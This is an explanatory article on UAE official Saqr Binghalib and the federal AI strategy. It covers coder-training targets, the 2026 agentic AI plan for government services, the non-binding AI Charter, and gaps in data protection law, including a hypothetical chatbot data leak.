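# Saqr Binghalib on the UAE's national AI strategy and governance

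## Who is Saqr Binghalib, and what case does he make for the UAE's AI strategy?

Saqr Binghalib (صقر بن غالب, also written Saqr bin Ghalib) is a government official in the United Arab Emirates. Official releases from 2022 to 2025 name him as Executive Director of the federal Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office (the AI Office). The office works under Omar Al Olama, the country's minister for AI, and helps carry out the UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 (the AI Strategy 2031), a federal plan to make the UAE a world leader in AI.

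The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Federal bodies such as the AI Office serve the whole country, while Dubai and Abu Dhabi also run their own AI programmes. The two levels overlap a good deal. Al Olama, for example, also chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy.

Binghalib's known public statements are short, and most come from press releases, usually to mark a workshop, a graduation or a signing. In them, he argues fairly consistently that the UAE can become a leading AI hub if it hosts the field's events, attracts and trains talent, and partners with big technology companies.

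### The AI Office and its minister

Al Olama became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in 2017, the first in the world to hold such a post, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. In July 2020 he added the digital economy and remote work to his portfolio, which explains the office's long name, and in 2023 he became Director General of the Prime Minister's Office. The UAE Artificial Intelligence Office describes his job as improving government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them in various sectors.

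The UAE Artificial Intelligence Office mostly trains people, writes guidance and brings officials together with companies. Its news archive is the best guide to this day-to-day work, and is cited here by the top item for each year, *UAE leadership believes in adopting advanced technology to explore futuristic approaches* (2022) and *Emirates Post launches first edition of 52nd National Day stamps* (2023). The office runs an AI course with Kellogg College, Oxford, from which more than 400 government officials had graduated by August 2023. It also runs CodersHQ, a centre for programmers in Dubai's Emirates Towers. It published a guide to generative AI with 100 example uses in April 2023, and the AI Charter, a set of twelve non-binding principles, in July 2024.

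The difference between the executive director's job and the minister's is easiest to see in the meetings Binghalib and Al Olama attended and the agreements they signed. In 2023 the UAE joined the G20's digital economy talks as a guest of India. Binghalib represented the office at the first working group meeting, in Lucknow, according to the trade site Unlock Blockchain, and Al Olama went to the ministerial meeting later that year. At the Gitex technology fair in October 2023, Al Olama signed a training agreement with Core42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, while Binghalib signed one with Code.org, an education non-profit. Al Olama also chairs the federal councils on AI and on the digital economy.

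So Al Olama speaks for the policy and deals with other ministers, while Binghalib looks after programmes and represents the office at working level. Binghalib's job is to deliver a strategy that other people adopted, and he often praises it at events his own office organised. That praise should carry less weight, since an official in his position is unlikely to voice doubts in a press release.

### Does he still hold the post?

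It is unclear whether Binghalib still holds his post, and the post itself may no longer exist. On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced a new national body for AI, data and digital government, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The new Authority takes over the functions of the AI Office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the UAE Data Office. Al Olama is its chairman, and it reports directly to the Cabinet. The official announcement, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, does not mention Binghalib or who will manage the Authority under its chairman.

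A second name adds to the confusion. The Khalifa University's *Dr. Abdelrahman Al Mahmoud*, a short biography, has Al Mahmoud as "Director" of the AI Office, which looks at first like a replacement. It need not be one. Rasha Abdel Moneim interviewed him in September 2026 for Al Bayan's *عبد الرحمن محمود لـ"البيان": نوطّن الحلول الرقمية لنبني اقتصاد المستقبل بالكفاءات* (2026), and there his Arabic title is *mudir al-idara*, the director of a department. An office can have several of those beneath one executive director. (The interview also refers to the AI Office as a going concern, three months after the announcement of the Authority, so the merger may have taken some time.)

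It is therefore safest to describe Binghalib as executive director of the AI Office until at least 2025. His role in the new structure, if any, is unknown. The official releases also omit his education and earlier career.

### What he has said in public

The table lists his remarks in the 2022 and 2023 archives of the UAE Artificial Intelligence Office, along with the Lucknow meeting and his comments before two later conferences. If a release has no date, its place in the archive gives an approximate one.

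| Date | Occasion | His main point |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2022 | Workshop on managing remote staff | Government and companies should design remote work together |
| 12 October 2022 | Graduation from Sibaq Lahja, a student programme in Arabic language processing | Partnerships help coders to develop and show their work |
| 23 December 2022 | G20 event on big data and AI in government | The AI strategy should make the UAE a leading hub |
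| Late December 2022 | AI and blockchain training for bank staff | Adopting technology builds a knowledge economy |
| February 2023 | G20 working group, Lucknow | The UAE invests in digital skills and applies AI across sectors |
| March 2023 | Workshop on cloud computing | Experts should meet and share experience |
| 24 March 2023 | Panel at FAIR 2023, an AI research event | Government, companies and universities should align their research |
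| Late March 2023 | Minecraft workshop for children aged 10 to 12 | Early coding skills prepare children for the future |
| Spring 2023 | Workshop on the metaverse in higher education | Foreign technology companies bring in new devices and skills |
| Spring 2023 | Workshop on 3D design in virtual reality | Hands-on experience helps people to adopt technology |
| 15 May 2023 | Graduation from a Samsung AI course | Private partnerships are pivotal to the AI strategy |
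| June 2023 | Contest to build lesson-planning tools with ChatGPT | Competition will improve teaching |
| Mid-2023 | Session with companies on generative AI policy | Generative AI should grow in line with national values |
| October 2023 | Agreement with Code.org | Partnerships cultivate talent at home and from abroad |
| 2024 and 2025 | Remarks before the Machines Can See summits | Events, talent and partnerships support the UAE as a hub |

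Two of these were panel or conference appearances with other speakers, most of the rest are comments for the press, and none is an interview. They are largely paraphrased. The state news agency WAM wrote up many of them in its house style, quoting only an occasional sentence, so it is hard to know how much of the wording is his. Their general meaning is probably a safer guide to his views than any particular phrase.

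### The AI Strategy 2031

The UAE announced its first AI strategy in October 2017, at about the time it appointed Al Olama. The Cabinet adopted the fuller version, with its 2031 horizon, in April 2019. It has eight objectives:

1. Build the country's reputation as a destination for AI.
2. Use AI to make priority sectors more competitive.
3. Develop a supportive environment for AI companies.
4. Adopt AI in government and customer services.
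5. Attract and train people for the jobs that AI will create.
6. Bring leading researchers to work with industry.
7. Provide the data and infrastructure to make the country a test bed for AI.
8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

Press coverage usually gives the strategy's economic target as AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth. It would be unwise to read much into this number, because forecasts of this kind differ enormously. The consultancy PwC expects AI to add $320 billion to the Middle East by 2030, according to a Mastercard announcement in the 2023 archive, while Abdel Moneim's article for Al Bayan gives a target of $60 billion for the region by the same year. These figures may well measure different things, but $60 billion for the whole region is less than the UAE alone is supposed to gain.

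Al Olama's office leads the implementation, according to Business Today's *H.E. Omar Sultan Al Olama*, a trade-press profile. The UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain, which the government created in February 2018 and re-formed in 2021, handled much of the coordination. Its members include senior officials from federal ministries and the heads of digital government in the emirates. In March 2023 it had twelve sub-committees, for fields such as health, energy and transport, and was reviewing 60 initiatives in the strategy's second phase. The new Authority is now responsible for developing and leading the national strategy.

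Binghalib has touched on most of the eight objectives, including public services and regulation, but he keeps coming back to reputation, partnerships and, above all, talent.

### His argument, step by step

His broadest claim is that adopting advanced technology is a top priority for a government that wants a sustainable economy "based on knowledge and innovation". He made it in connection with a programme that the AI Office ran in late December 2022 for employees of ADCB, an Abu Dhabi bank. He said the programme would develop specialists who could design cyber security for blockchain systems. The bank staff heard about the AI strategy from one of the office's project managers, attended a workshop on blockchain in banking from the analysis company Chainalysis, and toured the Museum of the Future.

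This was a sensible event for a bank, but it has little bearing on the claim. It was mostly about blockchain, not AI, and the release has no figures for how many people attended or how they later used what they learned.

He came closer to real evidence at the G20 event the same month, when he cited graduates of the government's AI course who worked at the Ministry of Health. They had studied how to use the country's large health database to train algorithms that help prevent disease. His argument needs examples like this, which connect the training course to work that someone might use. However, the published account of his remarks includes no results from the study, and this seems to be the only such example he gave in 2022 and 2023.

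Sibaq Lahja, the Arabic language programme, is a better argument for training than Binghalib made it sound. It addressed a real problem. Al Olama said in 2023 that Arabic made up 3% of online content, in a region with 350 million speakers. The AI Office and Cisco, the American networking company, planned to select 25 university students, train them in Python, machine learning and language processing, and then have them work in teams on practical problems. At the graduation Binghalib spoke of "the great impact of effective partnerships". The only result given in the release was that the winning team had "achieved 95 percent" in applying what they had learned to AI systems in Arabic, with no explanation of what the percentage measured. A score on a standard language test, or an application with some users, would have supported his case better.

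He is more specific about why partnerships matter. In May 2023 more than 90 students finished a three-month AI course that Samsung ran with the National Program for Coders, and Binghalib called cooperation with global technology companies pivotal to the goals of the AI strategy. Applicants already needed to know linear algebra, calculus, probability and some programming, so the course probably left its graduates able to do something with machine learning. The announcement of their graduation came too early to show whether they found work in the field.

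The agreement with Code.org aimed at a much wider public. Binghalib signed it at CodersHQ during Gitex with Fran Garcia del Pozo, the organisation's director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Code.org would bring its "Hour of Code" campaign, a short introduction to programming, to the UAE's national coding day on 29 October, and experts would hold a training workshop for students of different ages. Binghalib said the UAE wanted to cultivate "both national and international talent in digital fields" and to build networks through which institutions could share expertise. The published terms set no target for the number of students or schools. An hour of coding can usefully get a child interested, but a skilled AI workforce requires much more training, and he did not describe how the UAE would get from one to the other.

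Machines Can See is a conference on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. The events company Polynome held it at the Museum of the Future in May 2023, in partnership with the AI Office. Al Olama said then that hosting such conferences would produce new ideas and projects and help to achieve the AI strategy. Binghalib made a similar argument before the 2024 and 2025 summits. Taken with his earlier remarks, his case is that hosting events attracts talent, which leads to partnerships and makes the UAE a hub.

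Each link is plausible, since researchers do meet employers at conferences and companies do open offices where they can hire. Some of the most useful criticism of the chain came from speakers at the 2023 summit. Sharif El-Badawi, who runs the Dubai Future District Fund, an investment fund, said that a city hoping to become the next Silicon Valley needs talent, capital, private sector engagement and commercialisation. Binghalib's account covers talent and private sector engagement, but has little about who will fund new companies or how research will turn into products. Khalifa AlQama of Dubai Future Labs, a research centre, said that many organisations first have to put their data in order, which he thought was a bigger problem than the AI.

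Binghalib's final step is to assert, without evidence, that the UAE is becoming a leading hub. Others have supplied some evidence. Mastercard opened an AI and cyber security centre in Dubai in 2023, though it already had AI centres in the United States, Canada and India. Falcon 40B, a language model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, led a leaderboard of open models for a while that year, but it was the work of an emirate-level institute, not of CodersHQ or a conference. The chip company Nvidia counted more than 60 UAE firms among the roughly 14,000 in its start-up programme, or about 0.4%, which is well above the country's share of world population but well below what one would expect from a world centre. Al Mahmoud told Al Bayan that the UAE ranks in the global top five for AI, but did not name the ranking.

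Of the four steps, Binghalib can show that the events took place and the partnerships exist, because his office organised the events and signed the partnerships. For talent, he can point to courses and graduates, but he has almost nothing on what the graduates went on to do. He offers no measure for the hub.

### A test: the National Program for Coders

Talent can at least be counted, and the government set targets for it. In July 2021 it launched the National Program for Coders, which aimed to train and attract 100,000 coders and establish 1,000 digital companies within five years. Binghalib has repeatedly presented his office's workshops and competitions as contributions to this programme, so the programme is a fair test of his argument.

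CodersHQ opened in January 2022 with more than 40 partner organisations and companies. It offered courses, hackathons, internships and a skills assessment whose results employers could use in hiring. By October 2022, the UAE Artificial Intelligence Office had reported that more than 500 coders had passed the assessment and that a national coding campaign had attracted over 100,000 participations. It also said it had picked 56 "coding ambassadors", 23 of them Emirati, to promote programming.

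The last figure is about the size of the target, but it counts participations rather than people, and an employer wouldn't consider someone a coder for trying a coding exercise during a public campaign. Al Olama nevertheless called it a "positive indicator" that the UAE could reach the highest number of coders per head in the world. The number of people who passed a test is a much better measure of skill, and that was 500, or 0.5% of the target.

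In August 2023 Al Olama gave a larger figure of more than 30,000 people trained. That total covered several schemes, including the National Program for Artificial Intelligence and One Million Arab Coders, whose name indicates that it was not only for the UAE. Comparing the total with the 100,000 would require knowing how many of these people were in the country and how many could program when they finished.

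In early 2022, the office put the number of programmers already in the UAE at more than 63,000 across all sectors. This is probably the most useful figure, and it shows how loosely the government had framed its goal. If the goal was a national total of 100,000, the country was nearly two thirds of the way there within a year of the launch, mostly because of people who were already programmers. If it was 100,000 additional programmers, the total would have had to reach about 160,000 by 2026. Even a rise that large would not show that the programme had caused it, because the UAE was also courting foreign workers in other ways, such as a remote-work visa introduced in 2021.

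The five years ended in July 2026, a month after the announcement that the new Authority would absorb the AI Office. There appears to be no public official final count of coders trained and attracted or of digital companies established. The company target is harder to assess because the figures from 2022 and 2023 cover participants and partners, not new firms. Binghalib is not known to have commented on the outcome. When Al Bayan asked Al Mahmoud about skills shortages that September, he talked about a training programme for some 80,000 government employees and the coding day coming up in October. He said the office's priority for the next few years would be "achieving value", by which he meant better services, savings and tangible benefits for society.

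## How does he want government to use AI, and what has been done?

Binghalib gave his fullest known account of AI in government in December 2022, at the G20 event on big data and AI hosted by India's G20 Secretariat and foreign ministry. According to the UAE Artificial Intelligence Office, he described AI as an addition to a digital government that was already largely in place.

Binghalib said the government wanted advanced technology backed by a large digitised database, so it could rethink how it delivers public services. He credited the internet, especially 4G and 5G networks, with letting the government offer services on several platforms, chiefly smartphones. He presented the AI strategy partly as a way to provide such services and to plan development. He also wanted decision makers and experts in government to have better digital skills, so they could find new solutions to problems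 covered by the UN's development goals.

This order is sensible because an algorithm that predicts disease needs usable health records and someone at the ministry who knows what to use it for. His example of the Ministry of Health graduates has both, but the published account of it is garbled. It gives the field of their study as "climate change and earth", where "earth" may be a misprint for "health", and it doesn't make clear whether anyone built the algorithm. He then said that such abilities make AI ethics and data privacy laws a priority.

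He did not say which services should adopt AI first, how much a machine should decide alone, or how the government would know whether a service had improved. He also did not discuss software that acts on its own, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT had been public for less than a month.

Later that month he said coding programmes should give both government and companies digital tools, and his 2023 remarks in Lucknow and at the lesson-planning contest were no more specific. He is not known to have commented on Chief AI Officers, or on the AI agents that have been the main focus of federal policy since April 2026. The measures below are therefore the government's and are not evidence of his opinions.

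### From a council to Chief AI Officers

The federal government first organised its adoption of AI through the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain. A council like this helps with joint projects, because several public bodies may hold data on the same patient or driver. It is less useful for changing how one ministry works, since other people control the staff and budget in its members' own offices.

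The Cabinet created the role of Chief AI Officer, and the government selected federal officers in September 2024. Each one leads the use of AI inside a ministry or public body. In June 2025 officers took a two-week course with the University of Birmingham Dubai, and 50 of them spent ten days visiting technology companies in the United States that September.

This is close to what Binghalib asked for in 2022, when he spoke about decision makers' skills. Two weeks is probably enough to teach an official what to ask a supplier, but not how to audit what the supplier delivers. The American trip was similarly limited, because companies are good at showing what their products can do but have less reason to discuss where they fail.

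It is less clear whom the officers answer to. The best guide is a May 2026 framework, described in the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Under it, every ministry and federal entity forms a team that sets its own targets and indicators. The entity's minister or chief heads the team, and its leaders in services, operations, digital transformation and AI are members. The announcement does not mention Chief AI Officers by title, but an officer would presumably sit on this team and answer through it to the minister, rather than to Al Olama or the AI Office.

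Dubai has its own Chief AI Officers, separate from the federal ones. The emirate appointed 22 in June 2024, a few months before the federal selection, and every Dubai government entity had one by November 2025, according to the Khaleej Times' *Dubai's AI officer in every govt department is 'leading by example'* (2025). Abu Dhabi also has its own Dh13 billion digital strategy for 2025 to 2027. Both are emirate programmes, though they are easy to mistake for federal ones. At the federal government's annual meetings in November 2025, for example, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, who is both Crown Prince of Dubai and a federal deputy prime minister, met Chief AI Officers and talked about Dubai's ambitions, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025).

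### The 2026 plan for AI agents

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced a far more ambitious policy, under which half of federal sectors, services and operations would move to "agentic AI" within two years, or by about April 2028. An AI agent is software that carries out a series of tasks itself, whereas a chatbot mainly answers questions. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and the chairman of the Presidential Court, oversees the project. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce that runs it.

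The government will also judge ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the technology, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. This is a strong incentive that should speed up adoption, but it risks rewarding adoption for its own sake. A minister could score well by adding an agent to a service that already worked, or score badly for dropping an agent that proved unreliable in testing.

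The same Cabinet meeting approved some more routine measures that may matter as much. One policy makes digital records the official source of core data, and another has public bodies collect data once and share it securely. A guide for digital projects calls for feasibility studies and pilots. These measures are the closest in the 2026 programme to Binghalib's point about digitised data.

More than 400 senior officials met on 20 May to discuss the plan. Al Gergawi divided the work into five tracks, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). Al Olama, the AI minister, leads only the technology and data track, which covers procedures for adopting AI assistants, approved guidelines and secure infrastructure. Other ministers and officials lead training, internal operations, strategy and public services. So Al Olama mostly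 supplies tools and rules, while others decide how the government's work will change.

The government launched its first four agents at the same event. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes what they do:

- The procurement agent supports purchasing teams.
- The tax agent helps to verify data and review returns.
- The customer service agent finds information for the staff who deal with the public.
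- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians to fix faults.

Most of these assist employees and fall well short of the "autonomous execution and decision-making" that Sheikh Mohammed promised in April. Starting this way seems prudent, because a tax auditor can catch an agent's mistake before it affects a taxpayer.

The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November 2026, along with FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies can build and run agents. It also reviewed the plan for Mira, an assistant that will let people request government services in their own words from March 2027. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the strategy's numerical targets. The table compares them with the earlier targets, including a higher one for the Presidential Court that Sharjah24 (2026) reported in June.

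| Announced | Target |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Move 50% of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years |
| May 2026 | Train 80,000 federal employees and give them the productive capacity of 800,000 |
| May 2026 | Make complex decisions ten times faster, and improve their accuracy and quality by 100% |
| June 2026 | Move 75% of the Presidential Court's services to agents within two years |
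| November 2026 | Cut the time for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50% |
| November 2026 | Improve the quality and accuracy of government output by 90% |
| November 2026 | Keep at least 90% of agent systems on secure government infrastructure |

Some of these are hard to interpret. A ministry that gets 80% of its decisions right cannot improve its accuracy by 100%, because it would then be right 160% of the time. The 90% target might mean cutting errors by nine tenths, which would at least be possible, but the announcement does not define it or give a starting point. The targets for speed are clearer, and the later one is much more modest: halving the time a task takes makes it twice as fast, not ten times. (They cover somewhat different work, so the government has not necessarily lowered its sights.)

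The headline target of 50% has a similar problem. The federal government had 1,633 digital services in 2025, so half would be about 820. If every service counts equally, a permit that a dozen companies request each year counts as much toward the target as a visa renewal. The wording has also become looser. In April the goal was for agents to execute and decide autonomously, while the November strategy refers to models "supported by" agentic AI. Under a broad reading, an ordinary service would now qualify if an agent looked up information for the clerk.

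Al Gergawi said in May that AI gives people more time for their families and for new businesses rather than replacing them. He linked the training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews, but his targets did not include a figure for jobs. Al Olama had been blunter in October 2023, when he announced a scheme to "reskill, retool, and retire" employees. According to the UAE Artificial Intelligence Office, he expected AI to displace some types of job completely, and would offer early retirement to people near the end of their careers who did not want to learn the tools. If 80,000 employees could do the work of 800,000, the government would be unlikely to have enough work for all of them.

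### Activity and outcomes

Most of the published figures measure activity. In May 2026 the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was running about 140 AI assistants. Around the start of September the Cabinet launched 32 AI advisers, which assess the likely effects of proposals and make recommendations to ministers. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported that the government had signed up 17 technology partners for FedAI by 27 November. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reported that nine companies are to help with the training.

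None of these numbers is evidence that a service got better. Official statements also use the training figure in different ways. Al Gergawi gave 80,000 as the size of the whole federal workforce, the Cabinet uses the same number as its training target, and the announcement about the nine companies gives "more than 80,000". In late November it was still a target, not a count of people who had finished a course.

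At the May meeting, Sultan Al Jaber, a federal minister who also runs Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, said the company had 115 AI agents in its corporate services and 3,000 AI models built by its employees. ADNOC is not a federal body, so these figures show what a rich company with its own engineers can do and are weak evidence of what the ministries can do.

The government publishes yearly results for its digital services. In 2025 federal entities handled more than 308 million digital transactions, and satisfaction with priority services rose to 92%, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. User satisfaction is an outcome, and 92% is high, but the figure covers only priority services and the announcement includes no earlier figure for comparison. All these results also predate the agent programme.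 They are better evidence for the digital government that Binghalib described in 2022 than for anything AI has added since.

The best evidence on AI comes from a single ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology, which combined 15 services for industrial investors. Rasheed (2026) reported the results at the end of November 2026 in *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI*. Some transactions that used to take five days now take five minutes. Preparing an application for a customs exemption takes one minute instead of 15, and the ministry says staff save 14,600 hours a year.

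These outcomes are useful to an investor waiting on a permit, but they are smaller than the headline makes them sound. At about 1,800 working hours per person, 14,600 hours is the work of eight employees. It is also exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days, so it looks more like an estimate than a measurement. AI may not account for most of the improvement. The ministry also removed 275 fields from its forms and linked systems that used to require the same information repeatedly, and both changes would have saved time without AI. To isolate AI's effect, the ministry would need to compare the new forms with and without the assistant.

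The ministry tested the services with 12 of the country's largest factories before deploying them more widely. Large factories can give useful feedback, but they usually have staff who know the paperwork. A small firm applying for its first licence would be a harder test and probably has more to gain. The reported results include no figure for money saved and no error rate, so readers can't tell how often the five-minute answer is wrong.

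Nobody outside government appears to have measured the results of AI in federal services. Officials and the press cite studies of other things. Microsoft ranked the UAE first in the world for AI adoption in early 2026, at 70.1%, and Boston Consulting Group classed 42% of UAE institutions as "AI leaders", according to Zawya's *AI cements role as cornerstone of UAE's comprehensive development drive in 2026*. Al Gergawi used the Microsoft ranking in May as proof that the government's nine years of work had paid off. However, the ranking measures AI use in the country, which can be high even if ministries respond no faster.

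Research by the technology company Yango Group and the business school INSEAD comes closer because it is about government. Aletihad's *New research reveals how UAE rethinks AI in government* (2026) reports its conclusion that the UAE has moved past experiments and is now dealing with practical questions of leadership, procurement and organisation. This conclusion is a judgement about how the government manages AI and does not measure time, cost or errors.

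For now, the government does its own checking. The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviewed the agent plans in July, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). It met again in November to review government programmes, the newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported. Sheikh Mansour chairs the council and also oversees the project. Mira could make outside checks easier. Once it opens to the public in March 2027, anyone who uses federal services will be able to ask it for a permit, time the reply and see whether it is right.

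## What rules for AI does the UAE support at home and abroad, and what has he said about them?

In his clearest known remark on regulation, a single sentence at the G20 event in December 2022, Binghalib said that setting AI ethics and data privacy laws was a priority. According to the UAE Artificial Intelligence Office, he applied this to "saving and transforming" data across borders, which presumably means storing and transferring it.

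The remark is slightly odd, because the UAE had had a data protection law in force since January 2022. He may have meant ethics rules, the detailed regulations that the law still lacked, or arrangements with other countries. His office was certainly working on the last of these. In the preceding weeks Al Olama had met American officials to sign a joint statement on moving data across borders, and they discussed how countries with different privacy rules could still exchange it. Binghalib also praised the G20 for its efforts to discuss global developments, which seems to be his only published opinion of an international body.

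He touched on the subject again in mid-2023, when he told companies that generative AI should grow in line with national values. He is not known to have commented on the AI Charter, the dangers of advanced AI, the UN's work on it or the use of AI to draft laws. Press releases about workshops are unlikely to cover these topics, so his silence is not evidence of a view either way.

### The AI Charter

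The AI Office adopted the Charter on 30 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and it applies to every sector that develops or adopts AI. The UAE Government summarises its twelve principles:

1. Human-machine ties: AI should put human wellbeing and progress first.
2. Safety: systems should meet the highest standards, and owners should change or remove risky ones.
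3. Algorithmic bias: AI should treat people fairly and respect their differences.
4. Data privacy: privacy remains a top priority, even though AI needs data.
5. Transparency: people should understand how systems work and make decisions.
6. Human oversight: people should correct a system's errors and biases.
7. Governance and accountability: organisations should use AI ethically and openly.
8. Technological excellence: the UAE should lead the world in AI innovation.
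9. Human commitment: AI should serve the public good and protect basic rights.
10. Peaceful coexistence: AI should not compromise human security or rights.
11. Awareness and inclusion: everyone should have fair access to AI's benefits.
12. Treaties and laws: developers and users should obey the law that already exists.

Some of the principles are much more useful than others. The first, ninth and tenth are hard to tell apart, and the eighth states an ambition and doesn't restrict anyone. The safety principle is more practical, since it at least specifies what the owner of a dangerous system should do with it. However, the Charter has no tests, deadlines or penalties, and it names no regulator. The twelfth principle concerns compliance with the law, and a company that ignored the other eleven would face legal consequences only if it had also broken a law.

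### Which laws apply

The UAE has no separate federal law on AI, according to the law firm Al Tamimi. General laws apply instead, including those on cybercrime, criminal offences, civil liability and personal data. The European Union, by contrast, has a single AI Act with duties that depend on the level of risk. *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, a guide by the law firm CMS, answers "Not at present" to the question of whether AI legislation is forthcoming.

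The government has been more willing to make binding rules for particular uses. In May 2026 the Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on smart health applications and AI in the health sector, the Dubai Media Office announced. The technology site tbreak (2026) reported that the Cabinet has also passed a resolution on driverless vehicles, with controls for inspecting, registering and licensing them and procedures for testing new technology.

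This is close to Al Olama's argument in October 2023 that governments should govern the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The same language model can write a birthday poem or help decide who gets a visa. A rule about the model would treat both uses alike, while a rule about visa decisions can be strict without restricting harmless uses. Governing uses also lets regulators who already understand cars or hospitals oversee AI in those fields.

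The approach works less well if every sector uses the same model. A flaw in that model could affect health, banking and transport at once, and each regulator would see only the problems in its own sector. The approach also depends on having rules for each important use, and so far the UAE has written them for only a few.

By October 2026 Al Olama sounded more cautious. *Omar Al Olama* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports him saying that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight and accountability before it gains broader powers to make decisions. Risk-based oversight means checking a system more closely the more harm it could do. The principle is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's two-year deadline for AI agents. If agents have to earn trust first, nobody can know in advance that half of federal services will be ready by a particular month. Al Olama could resolve this by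 saying what evidence an agent needs before it may decide something alone, and who can refuse permission.

### Do light rules leave gaps?

Nidal Al Tunaiji raised the main worry about the UAE's approach in an opinion article for Al Bayan in October 2026, asking who reviews an algorithm's decision about someone's future and who is responsible when it is wrong. Al Tunaiji thinks the UAE has a historic chance to answer this well, with a law that divides responsibility between a system's developers, its operators and the bodies that use it. The Charter includes a call for accountability but doesn't divide responsibility in this way. *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), an editorial in The National the following month, argued that regulation across many countries is essential.

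A common argument against early or broad rules is that they hinder useful technology. If a 2023 law had required an official to approve every automated step, it would have seemed prudent then, but it would now slow down permit services at the Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology, which has cut processing times from days to minutes. Al Tunaiji accepts much of this argument and wants flexible law that gives innovators room, instead of rigid rules for a technology that keeps changing.

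This reply is fairly persuasive about AI in general, but it does not excuse leaving the data protection law unfinished. The law dates from 2021, and in June 2026 it still had no implementing regulations, according to Morgan Lewis. These are supposed to settle basic matters such as the legal grounds for using personal data, people's rights over it, transfers abroad and what a company must do after a breach. Their absence has given innovators little freedom, because companies have to guess what the rules will be, and the public has had little enforcement in the meantime.

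### An example: a ministry's chatbot leaks personal data

Suppose that a resident asks a ministry's chatbot about a permit, and it replies with another resident's name, address and passport number.

The leak is a failure of data privacy, one of the Charter's principles. Under the safety principle, the ministry should fix the chatbot or switch it off. Human oversight means that an official should be able to catch and correct the error, and transparency and accountability suggest that the ministry should explain what happened. But the Charter gives the person whose passport number was leaked no right to an explanation or compensation.

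The most obvious binding law, the federal data protection law (Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021), probably doesn't cover the ministry. As issued, it exempts government data and the government authorities that control or process personal data. It might cover a private company that ran the chatbot for the ministry, although the company could argue that it was handling government data.

That leaves the general laws. The Cybercrime Law would apply if someone had broken into the system to get the data, and the Penal Code if an official had disclosed it on purpose. An accidental leak by a chatbot doesn't fit either law well. The resident could claim compensation under civil law, but would have to prove harm, which is difficult if nobody has misused the passport number yet.

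| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| The ministry | Correct or withdraw the chatbot, as the Charter recommends |
| The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority | Check whether the ministry followed federal standards; its power to punish is unclear |
| The UAE Data Office | Probably nothing, because of the exemption for government |
| Prosecutors | Bring charges if someone stole the data or deliberately disclosed it |
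| Civil courts | Award compensation if the resident can prove harm |

The UAE Data Office was given the power to investigate complaints, audit organisations and impose fines, according to *Doing Business In... 2026* (Alkhaja, Jayousi and colleagues, 2026). But it never became fully operational, as Morgan Lewis noted, and the new Authority has now absorbed it.

The Authority is the most promising candidate, because its mandate includes setting standards for data and AI and ensuring that federal bodies comply. Al Tamimi cautioned that its practical importance will depend on whether it can make, supervise and enforce rules. But the Authority also runs national data platforms and oversees the design of digital services, so if it had helped build the chatbot, it would be investigating its own work. Al Olama, its chairman, would be answerable both for the spread of AI in government and for catching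 its mistakes. A separate inspector, even a small one, would be more credible.

A leak by a company in one of the two big financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, would be simpler to deal with. Both zones have their own data protection laws, and their commissioners have issued decisions and imposed sanctions. A customer of an investment firm in either zone could complain to its commissioner, but it is not obvious where someone should complain about a ministry.

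### Using AI to write the laws

The government also wants AI to help make its laws. In April 2025 it announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office inside the Cabinet. According to the Dubai Media Office, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid said the office would use AI to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system is meant to track the daily effects of laws and regularly suggest updates.

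AI could make legislation up to 70% faster, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*, but this is only a forecast. AI should be good at finding contradictions between laws and producing first drafts, but it can't do much to resolve disagreements between ministries. The missing data protection regulations would make a good trial. They are more than four years late, and slow drafting seems unlikely to be the cause.

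Faster legislation would also have drawbacks for businesses. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer in Dubai, said that businesses could expect their rules to change more often if the government realised the vision in its January 2026 white paper, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. Keeping up would be harder for a shopkeeper than for a large bank, which can employ people to track the changes.

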